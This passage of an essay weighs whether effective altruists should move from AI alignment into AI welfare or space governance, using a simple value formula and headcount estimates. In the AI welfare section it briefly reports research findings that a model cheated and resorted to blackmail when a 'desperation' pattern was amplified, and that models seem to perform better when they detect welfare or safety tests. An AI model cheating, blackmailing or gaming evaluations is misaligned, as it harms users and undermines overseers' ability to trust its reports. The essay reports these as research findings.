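| Generalist research | 6.3% |
| Technical AI safety | 1% |

Apart from management, which every field needs, the respondents' most common skills are more useful in alignment than in space law or the ethics of AI. Very few had experience in alignment research, but in 2019 hardly anyone did. The figures are seven years old, and people who answer such surveys may not be typical of the movement. Still, the figures don't support the idea that effective altruists' training suits the new problems better than alignment.

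In 2018, 80,000 Hours had the impression that philosophers, mathematicians and software engineers were relatively common in the effective altruism movement, that people trained in the arts and humanities were relatively uncommon, and that operations skills were in short supply relative to need. It advised members that a skill common in the movement was less likely to be their comparative advantage, and warned that the standard for philosophy research posts was very high because so many promising philosophers had joined.

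That advice compares members with each other. If a skill is common in the movement, that may be a reason for a member to do something else, but it can also be a reason for the movement as a whole to focus on work that uses the skill. Suppose one member in 20 is a good philosopher, compared with one person in 1,000 outside. A philosopher in the movement then has a lot of competition from fellow members and might be more useful running an office. But good philosophers are 50 times as common in the movement as outside it. If good alignment researchers are only 10 times as common, the movement has a comparative advantage in philosophy over the rest of the world. MacAskill's proposal depends on this comparison with the rest of the world, while a member choosing a role inside the movement needs to compare themselves with other members.

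The second comparison weakens once we consider who else could do the work. *EA research organizations should post jobs on philjobs.org*, by a research analyst at Rethink Priorities with a doctorate in philosophy, recommends advertising on the main job site for academic philosophers, on the grounds that philosophers suit much of the movement's research and are "desperate for work". If so, an organisation studying the moral status of AI systems could hire a trained outsider fairly easily. Outsiders trained in machine learning, by contrast, have well-paid alternatives. So even if the movement has plenty of philosophers, it may not be much better at the philosophical problems than the people an employer could hire instead. Its advantage there would have to come from the mindset, for instance if most academic philosophers are reluctant to spend years on questions that their colleagues find odd.

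There is little evidence on the mindset itself. In the 2024 leaders' survey, Rethink Priorities also asked which traits would be most valuable to recruit for. Good judgment, altruism and honesty scored highest, while creativity and analytical intelligence scored lower, though still above the midpoint of the scale. These ratings reflect what respondents want from recruits, so they don't show that existing members have these traits. A trait might even score highly because it is scarce. When asked whether the AI safety field should adopt principles such as scope sensitivity, an unusually large number of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed, so even this group didn't agree on how much the mindset would add.

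AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* comes closer to the right comparison. In 2024, AE Studio surveyed about 375 effective altruists and alignment researchers on their personality, demographics and opinions, and compared the two groups. But differences in personality are weak evidence of how much either group would get done in the other's field.

### Comparing oneself with the wrong people

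If members misjudge their own advantages, the movement will send the wrong people to the new problems even if it is right about its strengths overall. Ben Kuhn, in *Some stories about comparative advantage*, describes a member who was asked what kinds of people were in his local group and answered that there were all kinds, including mathematicians, economists, philosophers and computer scientists. Kuhn thinks these are all basically the same kind of person.

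He thinks this sameness leads to mistakes. Members who aren't especially outgoing leave recruitment to the movement's extroverts, assuming it has people as outgoing as the most sociable people they know. It has few people like that, so nobody does the work. 80,000 Hours has seen errors in both directions. Some members think they should do research because they are more analytical than most people, even though they are not unusually analytical for the movement. Others have exceptionally talented friends and wrongly conclude that their own skill is common.

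Kuhn suspected that the same thinking made it hard for the Centre for Effective Altruism to hire, because people thought somebody else would suit the work better. The Centre had five open positions and offered $1,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate. Low pay may explain the difficulty just as well. Kuhn put the bonus at 4–5% of a typical starting salary, which implies a salary of $20,000 to $25,000, and a commenter noted that the Centre was recruiting from people who could earn far more elsewhere.

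His experience suggests that being badly suited to a job is sometimes a poor reason to refuse it. He expected to be terrible at running Harvard's effective altruism group, and by his account its first year was a shambles. But because he had started it, better organisers could find it and take over. MacAskill commented that starting nonprofits certainly wasn't his comparative advantage in 2009 either, but that he was glad to have helped start Giving What We Can. He worried that thinking about comparative advantage makes people treat their abilities as fixed. The warning is fair, but it weakens his later case for the EA mindset, because a lawyer or a political scientist can probably learn to think about AGI if a philosopher can learn to run a charity.

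### Objections about the movement's biases

Some commenters on MacAskill's post worried that the movement attracts people who are too sure of one moral view. Effective altruists do tend to be more sympathetic to utilitarianism than most people, and overconfidence could do a lot of damage on questions such as which AI systems matter morally.

MacAskill is a poor example of the problem. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he argues against aiming directly for any utopia, because people need to make a lot of moral progress before they can say what an ideal future looks like. He prefers "viatopia", a state of society from which people could steer towards a future at least 90% as good as the best one possible. He thinks it would be very bad to make AI systems classical utilitarians and hand control to them. He is also unsure whether reflecting on their values would bring large parts of humanity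 to agree or leave all eight billion people still differing.

The leaders' survey gives some evidence about other people's humility, which his own does not. The attendees Rethink Priorities surveyed disagreed widely about priorities. Some would give about 25% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes and others about 80%, and the share for near-term animal causes ranged from about 10% to 40%. But people who share a moral theory can disagree about facts, so the attendees could still hold a narrow range of moral views.

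A related objection concerns how effective altruists frame problems. One example is gradual disempowerment, the possibility that people lose influence over society bit by bit as AI systems take over more of its work and decisions. Consequentialists, who judge actions and institutions by their results, will ask whether the outcome is good. But a democrat may think that people are entitled to govern themselves even when somebody else would govern better.

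Viatopia doesn't avoid this difficulty, because it still ranks futures by how good they are. MacAskill wants power widely distributed because he thinks any single actor probably has the wrong moral views and is less likely to improve them. Those reasons wouldn't apply to an actor with the right views. He also says many people who worry about existential risk favour intense concentration of power, hoping one strong actor could guide the world through a dangerous period. Koehler's definition of making AI go well includes preventing gradual disempowerment "to the extent good and necessary". That qualification is weak evidence because it is only a few words in a footnote, but a campaigner for democracy probably wouldn't add it.

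The objection seems right about this problem, and it may mean that the movement's advantage on it is small or even negative. One remedy is to involve people with other moral outlooks. MacAskill already wants this for AI character, asking for "lots of different voices". This works only if they join before the first few researchers have settled how everyone will think about the subject.

Other critics pointed out that AI ethicists and democracy organisations already work on some of the listed problems. David T's comment on Koehler's memo made a similar point about research on cultural bias and the effects of AI on jobs, where he suspects very few effective altruists work. MacAskill replies that almost no one else is doing the work he has in mind. In a March 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that companies are racing to build AGI without any picture of how people could live well alongside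 trillions of AI beings. He added that he is a moral philosopher and has no clue himself.

His reply is convincing for questions as distant as that one, but much less so for AI persuasion or the concentration of power, where specialists in propaganda, elections and constitutional law know a great deal that effective altruists would have to learn. These specialists may not be thinking about superintelligence, but explaining it to them could be quicker than teaching constitutional law to a software engineer.

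Even where MacAskill is right, his reply shows only that the problems are neglected. If nobody outside the movement works on a problem, there is no outside output to compare with, so O has to stand for what suitable outsiders would produce if someone paid them. Nobody knows how much that would be, because hardly anyone has tried paying them.

The last objection is that philosophical work may seem important to effective altruists because they enjoy it. Nat Kuhn, commenting on Ben Kuhn's post, similarly said that comparative advantage encourages people to stick with what they think they are good at, which tends to be what they like. 80,000 Hours partly defends enjoyment, since people who suit their work achieve more and are more likely to persist. In the earlier formula, w × a / L, enjoying a problem may suggest a higher *a*, the person's productivity, but it is not evidence about *w*, the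 importance of progress. A philosopher who wants to check for this bias could ask whether they would give the field money to hire someone else, or spend a year doing its accounts.

### How someone could measure the difference

A proper test would measure the average output of effective altruists and of outsiders, both in alignment and on one of the new problems. Researchers would have to decide in advance who counts as an effective altruist, for example anyone who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge or attended one of the movement's conferences before entering the field. Reviewers would then rate samples of work without knowing who produced them. At least some reviewers should come from outside the movement, because otherwise it would be judging work that it also funds and does.

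The result would still be noisy, because the uncertainty in all four averages adds up. If each average has a standard error of 20%, the comparison between the two edges has a standard error of about 40%. A finding that the movement's edge is one and a half times as large on the new problem would then be only about one standard error from no difference. Cutting the standard error of each average to 10% would raise that to about two. This would take about 100 people in each group if output varies as much as in the log-normal example of job applicants, and the young fields may not have that many.

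Selection bias is harder to fix than noise. The few outsiders who enter a strange new field early are probably exceptional, and the effective altruists who leave alignment for that field may be the ones who were doing badly in alignment. A funder could reduce the bias by running a fellowship for effective altruists and outsiders who are willing to work in either field, and assigning them to one at random. A fellowship of a few months would be too short for founding a research agenda, which is Rose's example of where effective altruists outperform, but long enough to see who produces useful work from a vague question.

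Someone considering a move between fields could spend a month on a project in each and ask an experienced person in each how the result compares with what other candidates would have done. Aaron Tucker, another commenter on Kuhn's post, noticed that many effective altruists hear the general argument about comparative advantage and assume it applies to them, without asking the people who do the hiring.

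## A worked comparison: AI welfare

Suppose someone does three times as much alignment research in a year as an ordinary researcher and is considering a switch to AI welfare. The formula w × a / L takes three numbers for each field: the weight of the problem (w), the person's productivity (a) and the labour already in the field (L). For AI welfare, the labour is the easiest to estimate, and even that estimate is little better than a guess.

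### Who works on AI welfare and who pays them

Birnbaum (2026), in *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds*, estimates that fewer than 50 people work full-time on digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have experiences or interests of their own. He puts the field's funding in the low millions of dollars. He doesn't break either figure down by employer, and nobody else seems to have done so. His estimate of full-time workers is well below the roughly 150 people who attended a conference on the subject in Berkeley in November 2025.

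His two figures, 50 people and $5 million a year, are hard to reconcile. Eleos AI Research, the nonprofit that organised the conference, advertised a salary of $201,634 to $428,982 for a research scientist. Even at the bottom of that range, $5 million a year would pay fewer than 25 people, with nothing left for rent or computing. Both figures could still be right if companies and universities pay many of the 50 out of their own budgets.

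Two issues of a newsletter on the field, Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution* and *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI*, give a partial picture of the employers in 2026:

| Employer | Known staff and hiring |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model welfare programme, plus research fellows |
| Eleos AI Research | At least four senior staff; hiring research scientists and a head of operations in June |
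| Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy, New York University | A director; hiring one full-time and one part-time researcher early in the year |
| AI Cognition Initiative, Rethink Priorities | A lead researcher and a team of unstated size |
| Cambridge Digital Minds, University of Cambridge | A director; new in 2026 |
| Reciprocal Research | A director; new in 2026 |

Kyle Fish joined Anthropic's alignment science team in September 2024 as the company's first full-time employee on AI welfare, according to Transformer's *Anthropic has hired an 'AI welfare' researcher*. Anthropic argued in *Exploring model welfare* (2025) that models can now communicate, plan and pursue goals well enough to make their welfare worth investigating. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have now all hired philosophers, psychologists or ethicists for such work, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in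 Bai's *Anthropic, DeepMind e Meta assumono filosofi per studiare la coscienza dell'IA* (2026). Google DeepMind's recruit is the Cambridge researcher Henry Shevlin.

Some of these hires already worked in the field, so they did not add to its size. The philosopher Patrick Butlin, now at Eleos, used to work at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which also studied digital minds and closed in 2025. Fifty full-time workers therefore seems a reasonable middle estimate for late 2026.

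Outside the companies, much of the money comes from a few donors. Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital Minds in 2025* describes a joint funding call by Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and the Navigation Fund as the first large-scale call for research and other work on AI consciousness and moral status. It also mentions that the Astera Institute plans to spend more than $600 million over ten years on how the brain produces conscious experience, cognition and intelligent behaviour. If a tenth of that spending helps settle which systems are conscious, it is worth about $6 million a year to AI welfare, probably more than everything Birnbaum counted.

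### How much the work matters

Birnbaum went to the Berkeley conference thinking digital minds might be a top cause. He left more sceptical because, although the stakes could be enormous, people seemed to have only weak ways of affecting them. He worries that the basic questions are too hard to answer before the first digital minds arrive, and that later AI systems will answer them better. One reason to act early is that early habits can be hard to change. He cites the philosopher Andreas Mogensen's suggestion that factory farming persists largely because it became entrenched before people had thought seriously about it.

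*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2025) suggests that hundreds of millions of digital minds could exist by 2050, but the figure could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. In a survey by the newsletter's editors, most experts gave at least a 50% chance that conscious AI would arrive by 2050, and at least a 4.5% chance that it already existed in 2025. Birnbaum warns that people who think AI consciousness is likely are more likely to become experts in it.

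In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Suleyman (2026) rejects the idea outright. He says AIs don't feel or suffer, and that a model which believes it may have rights could be impossible to control. He runs Microsoft's AI division, so he has a commercial interest in people treating models as tools. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who has no such obvious interest, argues that consciousness belongs to living things rather than to computation. If he is right, progress in today's kind of AI will never produce a system that can suffer.

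The weight of AI welfare therefore depends on p, the chance that AI systems built in the next few decades can be harmed:

w = p × b + (1 − p) × c.

Here b is what the work is worth if they can be harmed, and c is what it is worth if they can't. Setting b at 4 and p at 50%, with c at zero, gives the weight of 2 from the earlier invented example. Other values of p and c give these weights:

| Chance that AI systems can be harmed | c = −0.5 | c = 0 | c = 0.5 |
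|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.28 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 25% | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| 50% | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 80% | 3.10 | 3.20 | 3.30 |

Suleyman's argument implies that c is negative, because the work then makes AI harder to control and benefits nobody. But c could be positive. Anthropic's researchers found 171 patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that work somewhat like emotions. When they strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model cheated on tasks and resorted to blackmail more often. This finding is useful for safety even if the model feels nothing. The sign of c makes little difference to someone who thinks p is 80%, but at 5% it determines whether the work does good or harm.

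The survey's 50% is probably too high for p, because a system could be conscious without anything feeling good or bad to it. If half of conscious systems can feel pleasure or pain, p falls to 25%. The philosopher David Chalmers would object that a conscious system has moral status even without such feelings. So p depends on a moral disagreement as well as a scientific one, and Chalmers thinks no existing test can settle the scientific one.

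The comparison is also harder for people who care mainly about the far future. Birnbaum points out that much of the value usually claimed for AI safety seems to rely on huge future populations of digital minds with lives worth living. Anyone who gives more weight to AI welfare because there may be so many digital minds should give more weight to alignment too.

### What an alignment researcher could do there

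How productive someone would be in AI welfare depends on which part of the work they take up:

| Task | Who is best placed to do it |
|---|---|
| Deciding what would give an AI system moral status | Philosophers |
| Turning theories of consciousness into signs to look for in a model | Scientists of consciousness, with philosophers and engineers |
| Measuring a model's preferences and internal states | Engineers who can run and alter models |
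| Working out how the law should treat AI systems | Lawyers |
| Running workshops and organisations | Generalists |

An alignment researcher has little to add to the legal work. Legislators in Ohio, South Carolina and Washington have introduced bills against legal personhood for AI, and judging those bills takes legal training. Eleos wants to hold a workshop for legal experts, and MATS's *Rosie Campbell (Eleos)* advertises for generalists to help run such events. The second task, assessing AI systems for consciousness, requires a mix of skills. Rethink Priorities' Digital Consciousness Model scores systems on more than 200 indicators taken from 13 theories of consciousness. This requires someone who understands the theories, and perhaps someone else to check whether a language model meets the criteria.

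The experiments suit alignment researchers best. Asharq Al-Awsat's *هل يتسبب التعامل مع الذكاء الاصطناعي ككيان واعٍ في تفاقم خطورته؟* describes one by Cameron Berg, the founder of Reciprocal Research, and a colleague. They used phrases about feelings such as relief or terror to find the matching patterns of activity inside language models, then activated those patterns while the models read descriptions of two arbitrary environments. When later asked which environment they preferred, the models tended to choose the one paired with the positive pattern, even when the text was identical. Berg concludes that internal states affect what models do, but not that models feel them. Seth finds the result unsurprising, since models learn from human writing how people describe emotions and act on them.

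Some experiments don't require access to a model's internals. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) describes how five models from different developers treated other AI systems in seven settings. Claude Opus 4.8 generally showed the most consideration, for example by supporting a subordinate agent that expressed distress. Cassel and Azarbal were Anthropic fellows, but an outside group with enough money to run the models could probably do similar work.

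The fifty-first researcher could improve the tests. Anthropic interviews its models about their circumstances before releasing them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noticed that, in one assessment, the internal signs of happiness rose once the model detected that the welfare team was asking. He takes this as evidence that models learn to perform well on the tests. Alignment researchers face the same problem with models that behave better when they detect a safety test, so their experience should carry over. One proposal quoted in the comments on Birnbaum's post is to train models on questions about themselves that have known answers, and to limit the training that biases what they say about their feelings.

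Even a perfect version of this project might not tell anyone whether a model suffers. david_reinstein, the commenter who quoted it, asks why the part of a system that talks should have any access to the part that feels, if there is one. Birnbaum replies that people seem to have access to their own experiences, and that this shows up in what they say and do. But people had feelings long before they were taught to talk about them, whereas language models learned the talk first. Reinstein's objection seems strong enough to keep b low, however skilled the researcher is.

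### Putting the numbers together

This person adds about 0.032 by staying in alignment, given its earlier weight of 10 and the highest technical headcount, about 940. In AI welfare, they would add 0.040 at the middle values below. All the values are illustrative. Each row changes one of them and keeps the others at their middle values, with b at 4 and c at zero.

| Input for AI welfare | Unfavourable | Middle | Favourable | Value added, unfavourable to favourable | Ties with alignment at |
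|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI systems can be harmed | 5% | 50% | 80% | 0.004 to 0.064 | 40% |
| The person's productivity | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 0.020 to 0.120 | 0.8 |
| Existing workers | 150 | 50 | 30 | 0.013 to 0.067 | 63 |

In the middle case, moving to AI welfare is worth a quarter more than staying, but any one of the three unfavourable values makes staying better. Moving is worth about a fiftieth as much as staying if all three values are unfavourable, and ten times as much if all three are favourable.

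The headcount matters less than it appears to in the table, because anyone who counts AI welfare broadly should count alignment broadly too. Birnbaum thinks a few thousand people work full-time on AI safety. With 3,000 people in alignment and 150 in AI welfare, the person adds 0.010 by staying and 0.013 by moving. With narrow counts of 600 and 30, the figures are 0.050 and 0.067, so moving adds a third more with either set of counts.

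The chance that AI systems can be harmed affects the comparison most and is the hardest input to estimate. An engineer who would be just as productive in AI welfare as in alignment should move if they think the chance is above about 13%. Someone who would be only half as productive as an ordinary AI welfare researcher should move only if they think it is above about 80%. A month's trial project could greatly help them estimate their productivity, but it would provide almost no evidence about whether AI systems can suffer.

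The weights are easier to judge as a comparison between individual researchers. In the middle case, the weights imply that an ordinary AI welfare researcher does almost four times as much good as an ordinary alignment researcher. Anyone who doesn't believe that should give AI welfare a lower weight, even if they agree that hardly anyone works on it.

These figures also leave out replaceability. A research post at Eleos pays well enough to attract other strong candidates, so the person who gets it may add much less than 0.040. Someone with a grant for a project that nobody else proposed is more likely to add the full amount. In its 2026 funding round, Longview was especially interested in AI introspection, legal frameworks, trade between AI agents and field-building.

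### Whether anyone can solve it without a pause

In the comments on *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, Wei Dai argues that several of MacAskill's problems may be impossible to solve without a long pause in AI development, perhaps several decades. Solving AI welfare may require understanding consciousness. AGI may by its nature concentrate power. Defending people against AI persuasion may require knowing what makes philosophical reasoning good, which could easily take decades to work out.

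Dai also worries about a movement that takes on such problems without admitting this early. Its members' jobs and reputations would come to depend on having promising solutions, and they would find it harder to support a pause. He credits his own self-doubt to years in cryptography, where other people kept finding flaws in ideas he thought were secure. AI welfare researchers rarely get such clear corrections.

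MacAskill replies that the aim should be expected progress, even if nobody fully solves the problems. He also favours slowing down, but thinks the first gains in time are worth the most. If value grows with the logarithm of the time available, stretching the most rapid period of AI progress from six months to a year is worth as much as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and is far easier to achieve. He suspects that returns diminish even faster, partly because a short delay keeps people from being taken by surprise. He also thinks people can help without slowing AI down, for example by preparing AI systems to work on these problems months earlier than they otherwise would.

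Dai answers that a near-optimal future may require solving all of the problems. He illustrates this with a formula in which the chance of solving one problem is 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10). If x is the length of a pause in years and there are four independent problems, the chances are:

| Length of pause | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
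| 20 years | 88% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

The second decade adds half as much as the first for a single problem, but slightly more for all four together, 27 percentage points compared with 25. On Dai's curve, going from ten years to twenty is worth about 28 times as much as going from six months to a year. MacAskill's preference for short delays could still be right, but only if the long pause is more than 28 times as hard to get.

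Dai's argument is strongest if failing at one problem ruins everything else. That is plausible for an AI takeover, but less so for AI welfare. A world that treats some AI systems badly but shares power widely could still be much better than one that fails at both, and it could improve later. MacAskill is right to look at expected progress when partial success counts. If it doesn't count, a pause has the advantage of improving the odds on every problem at once, so an able person should compare AI welfare with working towards a pause as well as with alignment. A pause looks less hopeless than when Dai wrote in 2025. By June 2026, Anthropic wanted the world to be able to slow or pause frontier development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had backed an international body that could slow it.

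Dai also distrusts MacAskill's plan to use AI systems to work on the problems. People have only their own judgment to evaluate philosophical answers, and it may be easier for an AI to produce answers that persuade them than answers that are right. Models seeming happier when the welfare team was asking is a small example of this difficulty.

So far there is little sign that AI welfare researchers are overselling solutions. When a reporter asked people at the Berkeley conference for convincing evidence that AI systems are conscious, the most common answer was that there is none (Transformer, *The very hard problem of AI consciousness*). Mowshowitz thinks people made little progress on the question over the past year (*Arguments About AI Consciousness Remain Highly Motivated and At Best Overconfident*). But researchers can be modest about consciousness and still oversell what a company should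 do about it, and the reporter heard little discussion of that.

Developers might also be able to prevent AI suffering without first understanding consciousness. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel wants to build AI that is unconscious according to nearly every theory of consciousness. Astral Codex Ten's *Anima, Bicameral* finds only three sketchy plans in his proposal, each with immense obstacles. One plan is to remove the structures in a model that resemble those linked to consciousness in humans, but the model may need them to reason.

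### What company hiring changes

Company researchers can study models before release, change how they are trained, and put results into products. Anthropic lets Claude end persistently abusive conversations, and now forbids sustained, needless cruelty by users toward its models. An outsider who repeats a company's experiments with less access will probably add little, so such work becomes less valuable when companies hire their own researchers.

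Checking AI companies' conclusions about AI welfare is especially valuable because their interests could bias them in either direction. Futurism's *Anthropic and DeepMind Now Quietly Investigating AI Consciousness* treats it as suspicious that most of the talk about conscious AI comes from the industry, which can benefit from making its products seem extraordinary. Andrew Roxby, commenting on Birnbaum's post, sees a danger of the opposite bias, because a lot of money may come to depend on denying that AI systems deserve moral consideration. Anthropic and Microsoft already take opposing public positions, and it would be unwise to rely on either company's staff to decide who is right.

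Anthropic included outsiders, Eleos and a clinical psychiatrist, in its welfare assessment of Claude Mythos. It has also consulted dozens of religious scholars, but it made them sign nondisclosure agreements and keep key parts of many conversations confidential, according to The Indian Express' *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them*. This confidential advice may improve the company's decisions, but other people can't learn much from it. Mowshowitz could criticise the assessments without special access because Anthropic had published the results he used.

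Company staff are also badly placed to write the rules that will bind their employers. A report by the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that AI welfare gets the least governance coverage of the 24 kinds of risk it examined. Shiller says that today's leading AI companies may not dominate the chatbot market in future, which is a reason to work on regulation as well as on the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Lawyers and policy specialists could therefore do a lot outside the companies, even if every developer had a welfare team.

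The alignment researcher's choice of employer depends on the project. Someone who wants to change how a model is trained should probably join a developer, though the salary will also attract others who could replace them. Someone who wants to check a developer's claims should work elsewhere, with funding from outside the company and an agreement that lets them publish their findings.

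## A worked comparison: space governance

Nearly everyone paid to work on AI welfare studies the question that interests altruists. Several hundred people are paid to work on space governance, but hardly any of them study who should get the resources beyond Earth if AI makes the economy grow very fast. The field can therefore be considered crowded or almost empty, depending on what counts as part of it.

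### Who is paid to work on it

80,000 Hours' *Space governance* estimates that 400–500 people work directly on the subject, including academics, corporate strategists, and staff at national and international agencies. The profile first appeared four years ago (Moorhouse, 2022), so the count may be out of date.

The main international forum is the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), founded in 1958. It had 110 member states when it met in Vienna in June 2026, according to the UN's office for space affairs (UNOOSA, 2026). *COPUOS at a turning point* (Martinez, 2026) reports that 84 nations took part. The United Nations' *List of Participants* (2025) shows that Algeria, for example, sent its ambassador, two colleagues from its Vienna mission and an official from its space agency. If 84 nations each sent four people, there would be 336 in Vienna alone. The estimate of 400–500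 therefore probably leaves out many people who work on space for only part of the year.

In June, the committee's working groups met to discuss nuclear power sources in space and how to keep space activities sustainable (UNOOSA, *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space*, 2026). Another group deals with the law on using space resources, but 80,000 Hours calls it slow moving. African delegations used much of their time to describe their satellite programmes (Space in Africa, *African Nations Set Out Bold Space Agendas at COPUOS 69th Session*, 2026).

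Outside the committee, national agencies write rules for their own industries, lawyers study the treaties at places such as McGill University, and policy institutes such as the Secure World Foundation work on law and security. They all have plenty to do because orbits are crowded. By mid-2025, about 12,000 working satellites and some 130 million pieces of debris were in orbit, and no international authority both monitored traffic and enforced rules. An operator loses money when debris hits its satellite, so it has a reason to pay for work on debris. Companies have no similar reason to pay for work on who may settle other stars, because the lack of an agreement won't cost them money this year.

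### What Article II leaves open

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, in force since 1967, forbids "national appropriation by claim of sovereignty, by means of use or occupation" or in any other way. A country therefore can't annex the Moon, whether by planting a flag or building a base. But the treaty doesn't define "national appropriation", which leaves two large gaps.

One question is whether the ban covers companies. The treaty requires states to authorise and supervise their private operators, but it doesn't specify whether those operators may own what a state may not. *Star Wars*, from the left-leaning think tank Common Wealth, claims that until recently people read the treaty as forbidding all appropriation, since private property rights depend on a state to guarantee them.

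The other gap is whether someone who can't own an asteroid can own the metal they remove from it. Fishing on the high seas is a similar case, because fishers own their catch but not the water. The comparison is reasonable for a few tonnes of lunar ice, but not for a company that mines an entire asteroid, because that leaves nothing for anyone else to use.

The 1979 Moon Agreement was meant to fill this gap. It declared the resources the "common heritage of mankind" and called for an international regime to govern mining once mining was about to become feasible. No major spacefaring nation has ratified it. Instead, a 2015 US law grants American citizens and companies property rights in space resources, and Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have passed mining laws of their own. More than 40 countries have signed the American-led Artemis Accords on space exploration, while China and Russia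 have a rival lunar programme with its own rules. Countries are thus settling the question in the miners' favour through national practice, before any treaty does.

### Who gets space if growth is very fast

Altruists worry about a much larger dispute than these. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers what would happen if AI and robots made it cheap to build industry beyond Earth. Earth intercepts only about half a billionth of the Sun's output. (The paper says two-billionths, probably a slip for one two-billionth.) A country or company that reached the rest of that energy first could turn a temporary technological lead into lasting dominance without attacking anyone.

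A head start matters more when the economy grows faster. Suppose two rivals expand at the same rate until they have claimed everything, neither can take anything from the other, and one starts three years early. At 3% growth a year, the leader is 9% larger when the other starts and ends up with 52% of the total. If both double every year, the leader is eight times as large when the other starts and ends up with 89%.

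The same could happen with other stars. The paper puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 10 billion, and sending a one-kilogram probe to each at 99% of the speed of light would take less than a minute of the Sun's energy output. If a settled star system is easier to defend than to conquer, whoever arrives first could keep it indefinitely. Whether defence is easier is uncertain, and 80,000 Hours lists the balance between attack and defence in space as an open research question.

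Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests ways to slow such a race. Countries could ban large claims or require international approval for them. They could also agree now on rules that take effect only after a trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) goes much further, describing a scheme in which every probe would carry a superintelligent AI to enforce a short code on the spot. Punishment from a distance would be useless, because news of an attack on another galaxy might take millions of years to arrive. The AI would protect property and stop anyone from endangering the universe or causing suffering on an enormous scale. It would also let no probe leave without a copy of itself on board. Forethought admits that a bad code could become permanent and that a bug shared by every copy would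 be disastrous. It would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce nothing beyond the code.

The idea comes from a supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects to the scenario's ending, in which today's distribution of wealth carries over into permanent rights over galaxies because people can sell their claims in space for assets on Earth. The post points out that whoever writes the rules could forbid such sales. The distribution of galaxies may therefore depend on an ordinary question of property law.

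### Counting the people who ask this question

80,000 Hours thought that fewer than five people were researching space governance from a longtermist perspective, perhaps amounting to one full-time job. Since then, Vollmer (2024) has given a workshop talk on space governance after AGI, and Forethought and the AI Futures Project have published the work described above. But most of these people spend much of their time on other subjects. The Forethought staff page for Fin Moorhouse, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, lists five articles between March 2025 and January 2026, and only one has "space" in its title. Five full-time workers is probably a generous guess for late 2026.

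Some people outside the movement work on a similar question. Ternier, in *Governing the Commons Beyond Earth*, considers how to share resources near Earth justly. She compares rules for deep-sea mining, which she tends to favour, with a system of mining rights held by states. At the June session of the UN committee, one delegation argued that principles from the high seas, including equitable access and benefit sharing, should apply in space (United Nations, *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 69th session*). Rules for the Moon could become precedents for the asteroid belt, so this work may bear on the altruists' question even if it never mentions AGI.

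### The same formula with two definitions of the field

The formula w × a / L gives opposite answers for the two definitions. The weights below are invented, and the values for alignment are the same as in the comparison with AI welfare.

| Field | Weight w | Member's productivity a | Workers L | Value of one more member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of space governance | 2 | 1 | 450 | 0.004 |
| Allocating space after AGI | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 0.100 |
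| Alignment | 10 | 3 | 940 | 0.032 |

With the broad definition, the member does about seven times as much good by staying in alignment as by moving, but with the narrow one, moving does three times as much good as staying.

The two results are consistent because they describe different people. The broad figure describes a newcomer who divides their time as the existing profession does, spending about 1% of it on allocation after AGI, while the narrow figure describes someone who works only on that. An altruist should use the definition that matches the work they would do. For example, the broad figure applies to someone who joins a space agency to think about galaxies but spends the year on debris.

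Combining the broad definition's weight of 2 with the narrow definition's count of five would give 0.4, which is four times too high.

It is harder to judge how much of the existing profession's work helps with the narrow question. The member's two options tie when the equivalent of about 16 people work on it. The other 445 specialists would supply the 11 still needed to reach that number if 2.4% of their work were relevant. Ternier's research surely counts for something, and so does some of the committee's work on resources. The field may therefore be too crowded to justify a move, even if none of those specialists has AGI in mind.

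With five workers, however, allocation after AGI scores higher than alignment even if its weight is only 0.16, about a sixtieth of alignment's. Because this score depends on such a small headcount, it needs the usual check against an actual project. The sixth researcher could draft a treaty clause requiring international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or owns anything found there. Forethought thinks someone could advocate such a clause without much pushback. This is a real task that apparently nobody in the committee is doing, but it wouldn't keep many people busy for long.

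### Who should do the work

The movement is willing to work on strange, long-run questions, which helps here, but it has few space lawyers or diplomats. 80,000 Hours recommends a background in law, public policy or international relations for most of this work. Technical people could still study whether rapid settlement is feasible, or whether attackers would have the advantage over defenders in a war between star systems.

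It may be better to get a space lawyer to change topic than to move someone out of alignment. On the figures above, the rest of space governance has a weight of 1.5 and 445 workers, so an ordinary specialist who leaves it gives up very little:

| Who spends a year on allocation after AGI | Value added there | Value given up elsewhere | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member who leaves alignment | 0.100 | 0.032 | 0.068 |
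| A space lawyer who is equally productive | 0.100 | 0.003 | 0.097 |
| A space lawyer who is half as productive | 0.050 | 0.003 | 0.047 |

The lawyer is the better choice if the lawyer is at least about 70% as productive as the member. That seems likely for drafting a clause but less likely for judging how quickly robots could build solar panels in orbit. The table leaves out the cost of finding and paying the lawyer, which a donor would have to compare with other uses of the money.

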